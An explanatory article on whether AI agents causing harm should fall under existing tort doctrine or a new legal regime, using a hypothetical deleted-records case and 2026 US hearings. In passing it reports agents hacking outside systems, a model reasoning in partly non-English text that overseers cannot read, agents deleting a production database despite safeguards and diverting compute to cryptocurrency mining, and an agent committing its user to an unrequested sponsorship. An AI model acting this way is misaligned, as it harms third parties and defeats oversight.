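# Should advanced AI get its own legal regime or fit into existing doctrine?

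## What would it mean for AI to have its own legal regime?

When an AI system causes harm, judges can apply existing rules about who pays when one person harms another as best they can, or legislators can write new rules for AI. The choice became pressing in the United States in 2026, after AI companies disclosed several cases in which their own models had hacked into outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

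A much smaller, hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A freight company is paying for too much cloud storage, so its office manager tells an AI agent to tidy up the company's accounts. The agent finds a folder that nobody has opened in fourteen months and deletes it. The folder belongs to a physiotherapist who rents space from the same storage provider, and the agent could reach it because the provider had set a permission wrongly. She had no backup, so her patient records are gone. She has never heard of the freight company or the company that trained the model.

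### The law she would start with

Some of the rules that apply to her case are common law, which judges build up decision by decision, following earlier rulings or explaining why they do not fit. Others are statutes, which legislatures pass. In the US, the law of accidental harm is mostly common law, and each state has its own version. "Existing doctrine" here means the general rules, from judges or older statutes, that apply regardless of the technology.

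The physiotherapist is a third party who has no contract with the company that built the AI or the company that used it, so she would sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Her most obvious claim is negligence. She must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused her loss. Perhaps the freight company should have confined the agent to its own folders. But if everyone she could sue was reasonably careful and the agent deleted the records anyway, she recovers nothing. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne raised this concern in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* in October 2026, writing that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties, companies have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework at all.

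Under strict liability, the injured person would not have to prove carelessness. The defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to only a few activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that extending it to AI would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

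Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from defective products. It is often stricter than negligence, but the victim still has to show a defect, and it is unsettled how far software counts as a product. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products so that people can bring such claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. That provision would be less necessary if courts already agreed that AI systems are products.

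The "agents" in agency law are people, which can cause confusion when discussing AI agents. Agency law governs when one person is bound by, or liable for, another's acts. If the office manager had carelessly deleted the folder by hand, the freight company would have to pay, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. Whether the law can treat a program as it treats the manager is a separate and harder question.

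A legal regime made for AI can take rights away as well as add them. One way is through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress passed a statute on AI agents that preempted state tort claims, the physiotherapist could lose her negligence suit even if the statute gave her nothing in exchange. Zephyr Teachout, writing in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), suspected that this was why AI companies wanted such a regime. She listed what they had been asking for, including a regulator that handles only AI and preemption of state laws, and argued that all of it would free AI from the law that binds everyone else.

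### What sets AI agents apart

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions such as running code or buying goods, with little human direction. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect unless a person acts on it, but an agent can carry out a bad decision itself. In June 2026, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that the most critical structural shift of the past year was from prompting models by hand to deploying agents that operate on their own. The developer is the company that builds and trains the model, and the deployer is the person or company that puts it to work, here the freight company.

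Plenty of older machines have hurt people without anyone wishing it. Agents combine three features that make the usual legal inquiry harder.

The office manager chose to have the accounts tidied and the developer chose how to train the model, but no human decided to delete that folder. This matters most where the law depends on a state of mind. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The lack of a human decision also matters for negligence, because a court will ask whether a careful person would have foreseen this sort of harm.

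Nobody can fully explain the act either, whereas a bridge engineer can usually say which bolt failed. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings adjusted in training, and its developers cannot simply read the reason for a deletion from them. Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and that record would be the physiotherapist's best evidence, but it may not stay readable. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and humans could not fully understand. He knew of no reliable technical fix, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

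Several companies also shaped the act. The developer trained the model, the freight company gave it a goal and a password, and the storage provider left a security gap. An intermediary software firm may well have packaged the model as a tidying tool. Each can blame the others, and there is little case law on how to divide responsibility among them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do.

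### Four steps instead of two options

People tend to treat existing law and a separate law for AI as mutually exclusive options. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects to a similar framing in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He writes that commentators on what he calls the technolibertarian right are demanding that AI companies be liable for damage, and treating that demand as an argument against regulation. Marcus finds the demand entirely reasonable but says the conclusion doesn't follow. He also quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who pointed out that relying on liability presumes that somebody can pass new laws for AI or work out how to apply the current ones.

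It is more useful to think of a ladder, on which each step up involves more law made specially for AI.

1. Courts extend existing doctrine. A judge decides the physiotherapist's case under ordinary negligence law, and in doing so says something about what reasonable care means when you let an agent loose on shared storage. No legislature does anything.
2. A gap-filling statute changes one rule for AI and leaves the rest alone. It might say only that AI software is a product. She would still sue under ordinary law, but the defendants would have lost one of their arguments.
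3. A dedicated liability statute sets out who pays for harm caused by AI, and on what conditions. It might make the developer pay regardless of care, or divide the bill between developer and deployer.
4. Advance regulation imposes duties before any harm occurs: testing, incident reports, audits, licences. An agency usually enforces them. If the testing works, she keeps her records. If it fails, regulation by itself pays her nothing.

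The boundary between the second and third steps is blurry, since a statute that changes one rule can grow into one that changes eight. A higher step is also not necessarily tougher on AI companies, because a dedicated statute can cap damages or grant immunity, while a common-law case can end in a ruinous verdict without any new legislation.

A country can also be on several steps at once, as Germany is. In June 2026 a German court took the first step, applying general law to a new product, when it held Google liable for its AI-written search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities", according to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*. The EU's new strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar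 tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. They are closest to the second step because they cover software along with ordinary goods. Germany is also on the fourth step because it is subject to the EU's AI Act, whose advance duties take effect in stages.

The American position is messier. On 29 September 2026 a group named Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law, over a July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face. Liu reported that the group wants an injunction (a court order to stop), not money. The suit is another example of the first step. On the same day the White House announced that AI executives had signed a document calling for "layers of controls and audits". Such measures belong to the fourth step, but the document lacks legal force. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding",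 Roll Call reported. Ten days later his AI task force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, but the consequences of not doing so were unspecified, according to Eastland. In Congress, the second and third steps existed as bills and drafts.

### Who stood where in the US in autumn 2026

The administration preferred the bottom of the ladder. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave his annual testimony on the international financial system to the House Financial Services Committee (Legis1). When Representative Juan Vargas asked about AI safety, Bessent answered that the best guarantee is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and that Congress should not give AI labs "a blank check on liability" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). About a week later, he told CNBC that the Hugging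 Face intrusion was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", according to Pringle (2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

Read literally, the first of those remarks goes well beyond existing law. It would make creators strictly liable for whatever their systems generate, whereas today a developer who could show reasonable care would have a decent defence to a negligence claim. Bessent was probably arguing against an exemption rather than proposing a new rule, though it is not obvious which exemption he meant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. In remarks reported in LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, described the industry's request as an exemption from antitrust law, the law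 against collusion. Such a waiver would let competitors agree to slow down together but would not affect the physiotherapist's claim. Still, Bessent's suspicion had some basis, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, as Bracken noted.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, took a similar position. Constantin reported that he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies and opposed a regime in which the government approves models. CBS News summarized his position in the headline of its September interview with him, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and he told the network that alarm about AI was "becoming a panic". Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies.

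Teachout does not share this confidence in the companies. She wants to keep AI under ordinary law because she thinks they are trying to escape it. Bessent and Sacks argue that existing law would work better than new rules, but legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability law may not be strong enough, and that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that even so "no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reported. Weil favours using liability against AI companies, but he argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil 2026) that three changes to the law have to come first.

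Hawley wanted new liability law, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. On 30 September he chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", before a subcommittee of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. By Liu's account, he said there, "If you break it, you pay for it". Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, were preparing a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Hawley's slogan fairly describes strict liability, but the plan he announced was narrower. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

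Hawley was also on the fourth step, since another of his bills, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced AI. Roll Call reported that the other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly worried about falling behind China, while Democrats concentrated on mandatory standards and reviews.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, dealt with the choice more directly than any other witness, but he declined to pick a side. He told the senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles" to new situations. He pointed to state negligence and product liability claims, and to federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive business practices. If he is right about those, Weil's "no one could be liable" is too strong, at least for civil suits. But Ohm also said "We do need new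 laws", for two reasons. He expected courts to reach answers eventually, but only after "a lot of confusing case law", and he thought hacking statutes written for human culprits may fail when no human meant to hack anything.

He suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. This would fill a gap in the Act, which already allows some civil suits, but only for violations of its terms, and those largely depend on what somebody knew or intended. According to LaCasse's report, he also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death, and Liu adds damage to critical infrastructure.

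Neither proposal would obviously help the physiotherapist. Nobody was injured, her records are not critical infrastructure, and a clumsy deletion through a badly set permission hardly counts as a cyberattack. Even if Congress adopted everything Ohm asked for on liability, she would probably still have to prove in state court that somebody had been careless.

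## Why write a law for one technology, and why not?

The negligence rules that would decide the physiotherapist's case do not mention AI. When American lawyers ask whether a technology needs its own law, they often start with a dispute about horses, which those rules do not mention either.

### The law of the horse

In the mid-1990s, the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook spoke at a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace and argued, in effect, that it was not a subject of its own. He published the talk as *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). The title came from a former dean who was proud that the law school offered no course on the law of the horse.

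Easterbrook pointed out that many cases involve horses, which people sell, race and get kicked by. But kicks fall under tort law and sales under commercial law, and a student who reads only the horse cases will understand neither. Computer networks likewise turn up in many branches of law without forming a branch of their own. He also expected his knowledge of cyberspace to be out of date in five years, if not five months, and thought lawyers' predictions about technology were probably wrong, so a law tailored to the technology would soon fit badly. Judges had not yet got the general law right either. They still disagreed about when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, even though everybody understood photocopiers. He argued that lawmakers should sort out intellectual property law first and then apply it to networks. Until then they should do, "By and large, nothing", and let people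 make their own arrangements.

He did want some changes. He wanted clearer rules where networks had made the old ones unclear, even if that took an amendment to the Copyright Act. He also wanted property rights in internet domain names, and technical standards that would let each file carry its own terms for copying and payment. Accepting an amendment is a sizeable concession, since an amendment to clear up one doubtful point is a gap-filling statute. All three proposals were meant to help people bargain, because people who can trade their rights can work around a legislature's mistakes. This makes good sense for authors and readers. But the physiotherapist had no chance to bargain with a freight company she had never heard of, so this reason for thinking inaction is safe does not apply to her.

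Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Chicago, was in the room. His reply, *The Law of the Horse* (1999), relies on examples such as the sale of pornography. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but a website of the 1990s could not. The same legal ban worked in the shop and failed online because the two places were built differently. Lessig concluded that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture. In cyberspace the architecture is code, the software and hardware that make some actions possible and others impossible. Because people can rewrite code, a government can regulate by pressing for different code, and programmers can undo a legal protection without asking anyone. Cohen (2023) fairly described the scheme as a "simple, flat taxonomy", but this criticism does not undermine the observation about code.

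Lessig conceded a good deal too. He accepted Easterbrook's test, that a special subject is worth studying only if it throws light on the whole of law, and argued that cyberspace passes it. He said he was not arguing for any particular regulation, and he thought collective action necessary in only a "relatively small number of cases". He suggested two legal remedies for spam, a new labelling law and the centuries-old law of trespass.

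His point is a practical one for AI agents. The freight company's agent could delete the folder because a permission setting allowed it. Blocking agents from other customers' folders by default would have protected the records better than any threat of a lawsuit. Either a statute or a single well-publicised negligence ruling could push storage providers towards that default.

### Later tests of when new law is necessary

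Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, asked why some inventions trouble the law and others do not. Her answer in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) is that the troublesome ones let people do new things. The electric can opener required no legal change, whereas in vitro fertilisation produced embryos outside the body, which lawmakers had never had to think about. She sorted the resulting problems into four kinds, and AI agents supply examples of each:

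- **A need for special laws.** New conduct may call for a ban, a limit or a subsidy that no general rule provides. Compulsory testing of agents before release would be a law of this kind.
- **Uncertainty.** Competent lawyers disagree about the legal result of known facts, as they might over which of the companies owed the physiotherapist a duty of care.
- **Rules that cover too much or too little.** A hacking statute that requires intent may miss an agent that breaks in without anyone having meant it to.
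- **Obsolescence.** The reason for a rule disappears. Treating a click as a sign that a person has agreed to something makes less sense when an agent does the clicking.

Only the first kind clearly calls for a law about AI. Legislators or judges can often deal with the others by fixing a general rule. But Bennett Moses doubts that careful "technology-neutral" wording can keep a statute working as technology changes. She puts more weight on courts, agencies and law reform bodies that continually revise the law.

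Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, looked instead for qualities that make a technology exceptional. In 2015, having already proposed a federal robotics commission, he named three for robots: they have bodies that can injure people, they do things nobody planned, and people tend to treat them as social beings. Jack Balkin of Yale doubted the idea of fixed qualities. As Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard note in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Balkin thought the confusion a machine causes depends as much on the law and society around it as on its design.

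An AI agent has no body, so by Calo's test it is a weaker candidate than a robot, although a program with a password can still do a lot of damage. It fully meets his other condition, unplanned behaviour. Balkin's approach would focus on the setting. If the agent had deleted one of the freight company's own folders, the company would have had a contract dispute with its software supplier, but one wrong permission led it to delete a stranger's folder, so the stranger has a tort claim.

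Crootof and Ard think it is a mistake to look for exceptional technologies, because most existing law applies to most new technology without much trouble. They want lawmakers to identify which kind of legal uncertainty they face. With driverless cars, for example, lawmakers could ask whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies at all, whether it still serves its purpose if it exists because humans react slowly, and whether a court, a legislature or an agency should decide. People who mix up these questions end up arguing about different things, as happened in some of the argument in autumn 2026. Weil's warning that nobody might be liable described the law as it stood, while Bessent's remark about the liability of creators was closer to a statement of what he wanted the law to be.

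The next step in their method, and the most useful for AI agents, is to choose a starting position. Under a permissive approach, companies may go ahead and the people they harm have to campaign to change the law, while under a precautionary approach the companies have to campaign. Developers are few, rich and well informed, whereas the people agents will harm are scattered and mostly don't know yet that they will be harmed. It therefore seems that developers will soon lobby against a rule that is too strict, while a rule that is too lax could last for years. After choosing a starting position, Crootof and Ard consider whether to stretch old law, write new law, or rethink the whole regulatory arrangement.

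*Technology Law* (2025), a draft of a free coursebook, has a part headed "The Obligatory 'Law of the Horse' Section". The coursebook came out in September 2026, according to the University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026).

### A recent case for doing less

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, gives the fullest recent defence of Easterbrook's side in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general". He wants lawmakers to prefer general rules, admit how little they know, leave courts to adapt the law, and allow innovation until it demonstrably does harm.

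His history of elevators is the part most relevant to machines that injure people. At first, judges asked only whether builders and owners had taken reasonable care. Many state legislatures later banned anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, and Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Such laws look silly now that hardly anyone operates an elevator for a living.

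The history is less one-sided than Dickinson suggests. In his footnotes, he mentions statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, but he does not ask whether they saved lives. He also cites an 1895 Wisconsin case in which the court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. The physiotherapist, who has no contract with anyone she might sue, would have faced the same obstacle in a claim against a manufacturer then. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in 1916, and some other states kept it for decades longer, so general law did adapt, but too late to help someone hurt in 1895.

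Dickinson is more persuasive about present-day doctrine. Defamation law already covers cases where a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, because liability depends on publication and fault and does not require a human author. He cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone company misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The company was liable for libel although nobody had intended the misprint.

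Accidents are harder. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and no expert can find the fault. Dickinson lists several things a court might do:

- leave the loss with the victim, who can buy insurance;
- presume carelessness, if accidents like this rarely happen without it, and make the defendant disprove it;
- hold the maker strictly liable for physical injuries;
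- ask whether the AI does less harm than the average for all the humans and AI systems that perform the task.

He declines to choose, writing that "Many could work". This shows that judges have options, but not which one they should pick. Under one option the victim pays for everything, and under another the manufacturer does. A judge who picked strict liability would be making about as large a choice as a legislature that passed a liability statute, but without a vote.

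### Rules, standards and a break-even point

Dickinson also relies on an economic argument from Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, who in 1992 compared rules with standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the details until later. Rules cost more to write because somebody has to work out their content beforehand, while standards cost more to use because lawyers have to predict what a court will call reasonable and the court then has to decide.

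An invented example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a precise rule about what AI agents may touch in shared storage costs $20 million to write, counting the studies and hearings. Under a vague standard of reasonable care, each dispute costs $200,000, much of it for experts who argue about what was reasonable. Under the rule a dispute costs $50,000. The rule therefore saves $150,000 each time, and

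$20,000,000 ÷ $150,000 ≈ 133.

The rule pays for itself after about 133 disputes. If agents change so fast that officials must rewrite it every two years at the same cost, each version pays for itself only if about 67 disputes arise a year.

The result depends on what one counts. Companies ask lawyers for advice far more often than they go to court. If 10,000 deployers each saved $2,000 on advice, the rule would pay for itself without any lawsuits. But standards become more precise as judges apply them. If early rulings cut the cost of a dispute under the standard from $200,000 to $100,000, the rule would save only $50,000 per dispute and would need 400 disputes to break even. These calculations also apply only if the rule is a good one, because a bad rule does damage every time somebody obeys it.

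Dickinson concludes that when facts change quickly, courts applying broad standards will usually respond better than legislatures writing detailed statutes. That is right for rare and strange accidents but less convincing for common ones. If businesses across the United States give agents access to shared storage, 67 similar disputes a year would not be many.

He also conflates how detailed a law is with whether it covers only one technology. He doubts legislators knew enough to write laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. That requirement is a broad standard even though it applies only to AI, whereas a speed limit is a precise rule that applies to every make of car. Kaplow's economic analysis is a reason to avoid detailed laws on a fast-changing subject, but not an objection to a broadly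 worded AI statute.

### Trouble with definitions

Whoever drafts a law for AI has to define AI. Defining it as "software that makes decisions" would cover a thermostat. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would leave out small models, which may later become as capable as large ones. "Software that acts without a person approving each step" is closer to what worries people about AI agents, but it also covers ordinary automated share trading.

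The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Dickinson's main case study, shows how a definition can go wrong. Congress passed the Act in 1986 with skilled hackers in mind, and it mostly covered government and financial systems. A 1996 amendment extended it to any "protected computer", which came to mean practically anything connected to the internet. The Act also penalised people who exceeded their authorised access, so employees who checked personal email at work against company policy were arguably breaking a federal hacking law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The Act may also now fail to cover AI agents that hack.

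If the matter is left to courts, judges will have to classify things too. They must decide whether software is a product, for instance, and fifty state court systems can reach different answers. Federal appeals courts disagreed about the hacking statute for decades before the Supreme Court ruled, even though they were all interpreting the same text. A legislature can at least write one definition and amend it. It can also avoid defining AI by regulating conduct, such as deleting other people's data without permission, whatever tool somebody uses to do it.

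### Too early or too late

In a 1980 book, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its effects well enough to control it sensibly. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and society, and changing it is extremely difficult. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) connects this dilemma with the idea that innovation increasingly outpaces the law.

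Dickinson takes the early half of the dilemma seriously. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the knowledge lawmakers would need is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it does not exist until those people make their choices. He says much less about the late half. If thousands of firms build their accounts, ordering and customer service around agents with broad permissions, and a court later finds those permissions careless, all of those firms will have to rebuild.

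Courts also act late by design, because they wait for somebody to be hurt and sue, and then for the appeals. They may not learn much in the meantime, since most lawsuits settle and many settlements are confidential. A legislature has options between acting without enough knowledge and waiting. It can require companies to report incidents, which produces the missing knowledge, or pass a law that expires after three years unless legislators renew it. Judging by the break-even sum, expiry dates also have a cost, because someone has to pay for rewriting the law.

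### Who gets to write the law

Early law may also protect established companies. Dickinson starts from the economist George Stigler's claim that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson's example is California's privacy act of 2018. Lawmakers rushed it through, partly with language from lobbyists, because they feared voters would approve a ballot initiative funded by a property developer. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Similarly, after Mississippi required social media companies to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. Dickinson also objects to Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from liability for users' posts, because offline businesses get no such protection.

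This is probably his best argument when applied to AI, and Teachout's suspicion of the AI companies rests on the same worry. Yet Dickinson admits that, even after lobbying, the California act "did meaningfully expand user rights".

Powerful companies can shape general law too. Courts can rule only on the cases that people bring to them. A developer that expects many lawsuits can settle those it would probably lose and fight the rest, so that the published decisions favor it. The physiotherapist will sue at most once. If her records are worth less than her lawyer's fees, she may not sue at all, and then no judge will decide what reasonable care required of the freight company.

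### The best answer to Dickinson

Dickinson warns against what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "Nirvana Fallacy", comparing a flawed reality with an unattainable ideal. He applies the warning to legislatures and agencies in detail. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration, for example, are too cautious because they get blamed for approving a harmful drug but seldom for delaying a good one. He offers no similar account of courts. He therefore compares legislatures as they are with courts at their best, which is close to the mistake he describes.

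His preference for letting innovation proceed "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm" also creates problems for his argument. The kind of hacking that AI companies disclosed in 2026 has already caused demonstrable harm, so the remaining disagreement is about who should respond. Waiting for harm is also a poor policy when losses are too large for any defendant to pay, a central concern in the economist Steven Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation.

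Paul Ohm's Senate testimony contains the most effective recent answer to Dickinson, although Ohm was not replying to him and shares much of his confidence in judges. Ohm gives two reasons for new laws. The first, that the case law is confusing, is a matter of degree, and Dickinson could reply that confusion is part of learning. The second, the problem with the hacking statutes, is harder to answer. Judges can remake negligence law to suit AI agents because they made it, but Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Judges can interpret that law's requirement of intent, but only Congress can remove it.

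## How far do negligence and product liability reach?

Judges can adapt negligence and product liability to AI agents without waiting for Congress, but they have hardly started. A Solicitors Journal review of common law decisions found no case directly about an AI agent that caused loss. The physiotherapist's lawyer would have to argue from general rules and lawsuits over chatbots.

To win in negligence, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach in fact caused her loss, that the loss was foreseeable, and that tort law compensates that kind of loss. These elements vary little between common law countries, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

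### Duty and breach

People whose activities create a risk of physical harm normally owe reasonable care to anyone they might hurt, so duty is not disputed in most accident cases. The freight company started the agent and would find it hard to deny a duty, at least if deleting records counts as damaging property. The developer was less directly involved and would argue that the freight company chose the task and supplied the password.

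OpenAI has already used an argument of this type. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued the company over a mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that the gunman had planned the attack with ChatGPT's help (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026). OpenAI replied, among other things, that Florida imposes no duty to prevent what third parties do, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). American courts often accept that defence when a human wrongdoer stands between the defendant and the victim. It should work less well when an AI agent causes the harm, because a program is not another person in law, and somebody built it and switched it on.

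The next step is breach, which is usually explained with a formula from the federal appeals judge Learned Hand. In a 1947 case over who should pay after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York Harbor, he compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected harm it prevents.

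Suppose a developer could monitor its agents for $1 million a year. Without monitoring, there is a 4% chance each year of a $50 million harm. With monitoring, the chance is 1%. The expected saving is

(0.04 − 0.01) × $50,000,000 = $1,500,000.

The developer could have avoided $1.5 million of expected harm by spending $1 million, so it was negligent not to.

This calculation is hard to make because somebody has to estimate the 4% risk. Monitoring removes three-quarters of the risk, so it is worth its price only if the original risk is above about 2.7% ($1 million divided by three-quarters of $50 million). If the developer's expert persuades the jury that the risk was 2%, the developer was reasonable and the victim gets nothing. Car insurers have decades of accident data, but a developer may replace a model before anybody has collected a year of reliable figures. Juries seldom do this arithmetic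 anyway, and instead hear what other companies do, what went wrong before and how cheap the missing precaution was.

The calculation also illustrates Hawthorne's worry about risks that care cannot remove. Even if the developer monitors, there is still a 1% chance each year of a $50 million loss, or $500,000 of expected harm a year. Victims bear all of that harm under negligence, whereas the developer would have to pay for it under strict liability.

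The physiotherapist is in a better position than most because the precaution she needed was cheap. The agent could have moved unused folders to a recoverable bin for thirty days instead of deleting them. Even a very small risk of deleting the wrong folder would justify paying for a month's storage.

### Proving that care would have helped

The claimant must then show that the loss would not have happened but for the breach. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", which creates an odd result for precautions that work only some of the time.

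The $1 million monitoring would have prevented three in four of the harms, so a victim could probably satisfy the test. If a simpler check costs $300,000 a year and cuts the risk from 4% to 2.4%, it prevents $800,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is plainly negligent. But it would have stopped only 40% of the harms. A victim who has only those figures can't show that the check would have stopped hers, so the developer could be negligent every year and never pay damages.

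In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, compares this problem to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient. He argues that courts can extend the solutions they found there. One solution, which many American states accept, is to compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. Under this rule, the victim in the simpler check example would receive 40% of $50 million, or $20 million. Since the harm occurs in 4% of years, the developer would expect to pay $800,000 a year, which equals the expected harm that the check would have prevented. The developer would then have good reason to spend the $300,000. However, most courts that accept this rule limit it to patients, so applying it to software would be a significant extension.

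Detailed records can make the statistics unnecessary. If a log shows that the agent read the name of the folder's owner before deleting it, an expert can say with some confidence that an ownership check would have stopped the deletion. However, the defendants hold the log. The physiotherapist can ask a court to order them to disclose it, but she would then have to pay an expert to interpret it. The lawyers, officials and academics whom IMDA consulted said that often nobody will learn the facts, because of cost, time or trade secrecy, and that even when everybody knows all the facts, it may be unclear how to divide the blame.

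### What counts as foreseeable

Foreseeability is supposedly the part of negligence law that AI agents undermine most. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that if neither can foresee the specific way the harm comes about, foreseeability becomes a fiction that courts apply after the fact.

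Courts have rarely demanded that much foresight, though. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, workers had left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where it exploded and burned him. The workers' employer was liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp would burn a child, even though the explosion was not.

The outcome therefore depends on how generally the judge describes the harm. Nobody foresaw that an agent used to save a freight company money would erase a physiotherapist's patient records because of a wrong permission, but by 2026 it was easy to foresee that an agent with the power to delete files would delete the wrong ones. IMDA cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and another that diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Each accident reported in the news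 makes the next one more foreseeable, which helps later victims but not the first.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has argued that failures of this sort are foreseeable as a class even when the individual failure is not. Yao accepts that this is enough to establish some duty of care, but not to divide fault among a developer, a deployer and a user. Lior herself recognises a second problem. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, paraphrases her as saying that with AI nothing is foreseeable and everything is. If "an agent may do something harmful" is a specific enough description, foreseeability excludes almost no claims, and only the breach requirement is left to limit liability.

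The foreseeability objection looks overstated for ordinary mishaps such as wrong deletions, unwanted purchases and leaked files. It is stronger when an agent does something that no agent is known to have done before.

### Losses that tort law leaves alone

The last element is damage, and the physiotherapist may lose on it because of a rule that has nothing to do with AI. Under the economic loss rule, tort law usually gives no damages for financial loss without injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses lost customers, but they could not recover the lost income from the gas company in negligence because the gas had not damaged their property.

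Courts give two main reasons for the rule. A single accident can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people, and people who have a contract can use it to decide who bears a financial risk. Only the first reason applies to someone who has never dealt with the defendant.

The economic loss rule matters so much for agents because they mostly work on accounts, orders and files. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap may be liable. But there was no physical injury or property damage, so a court that applied the rule strictly might never consider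 the missing cap.

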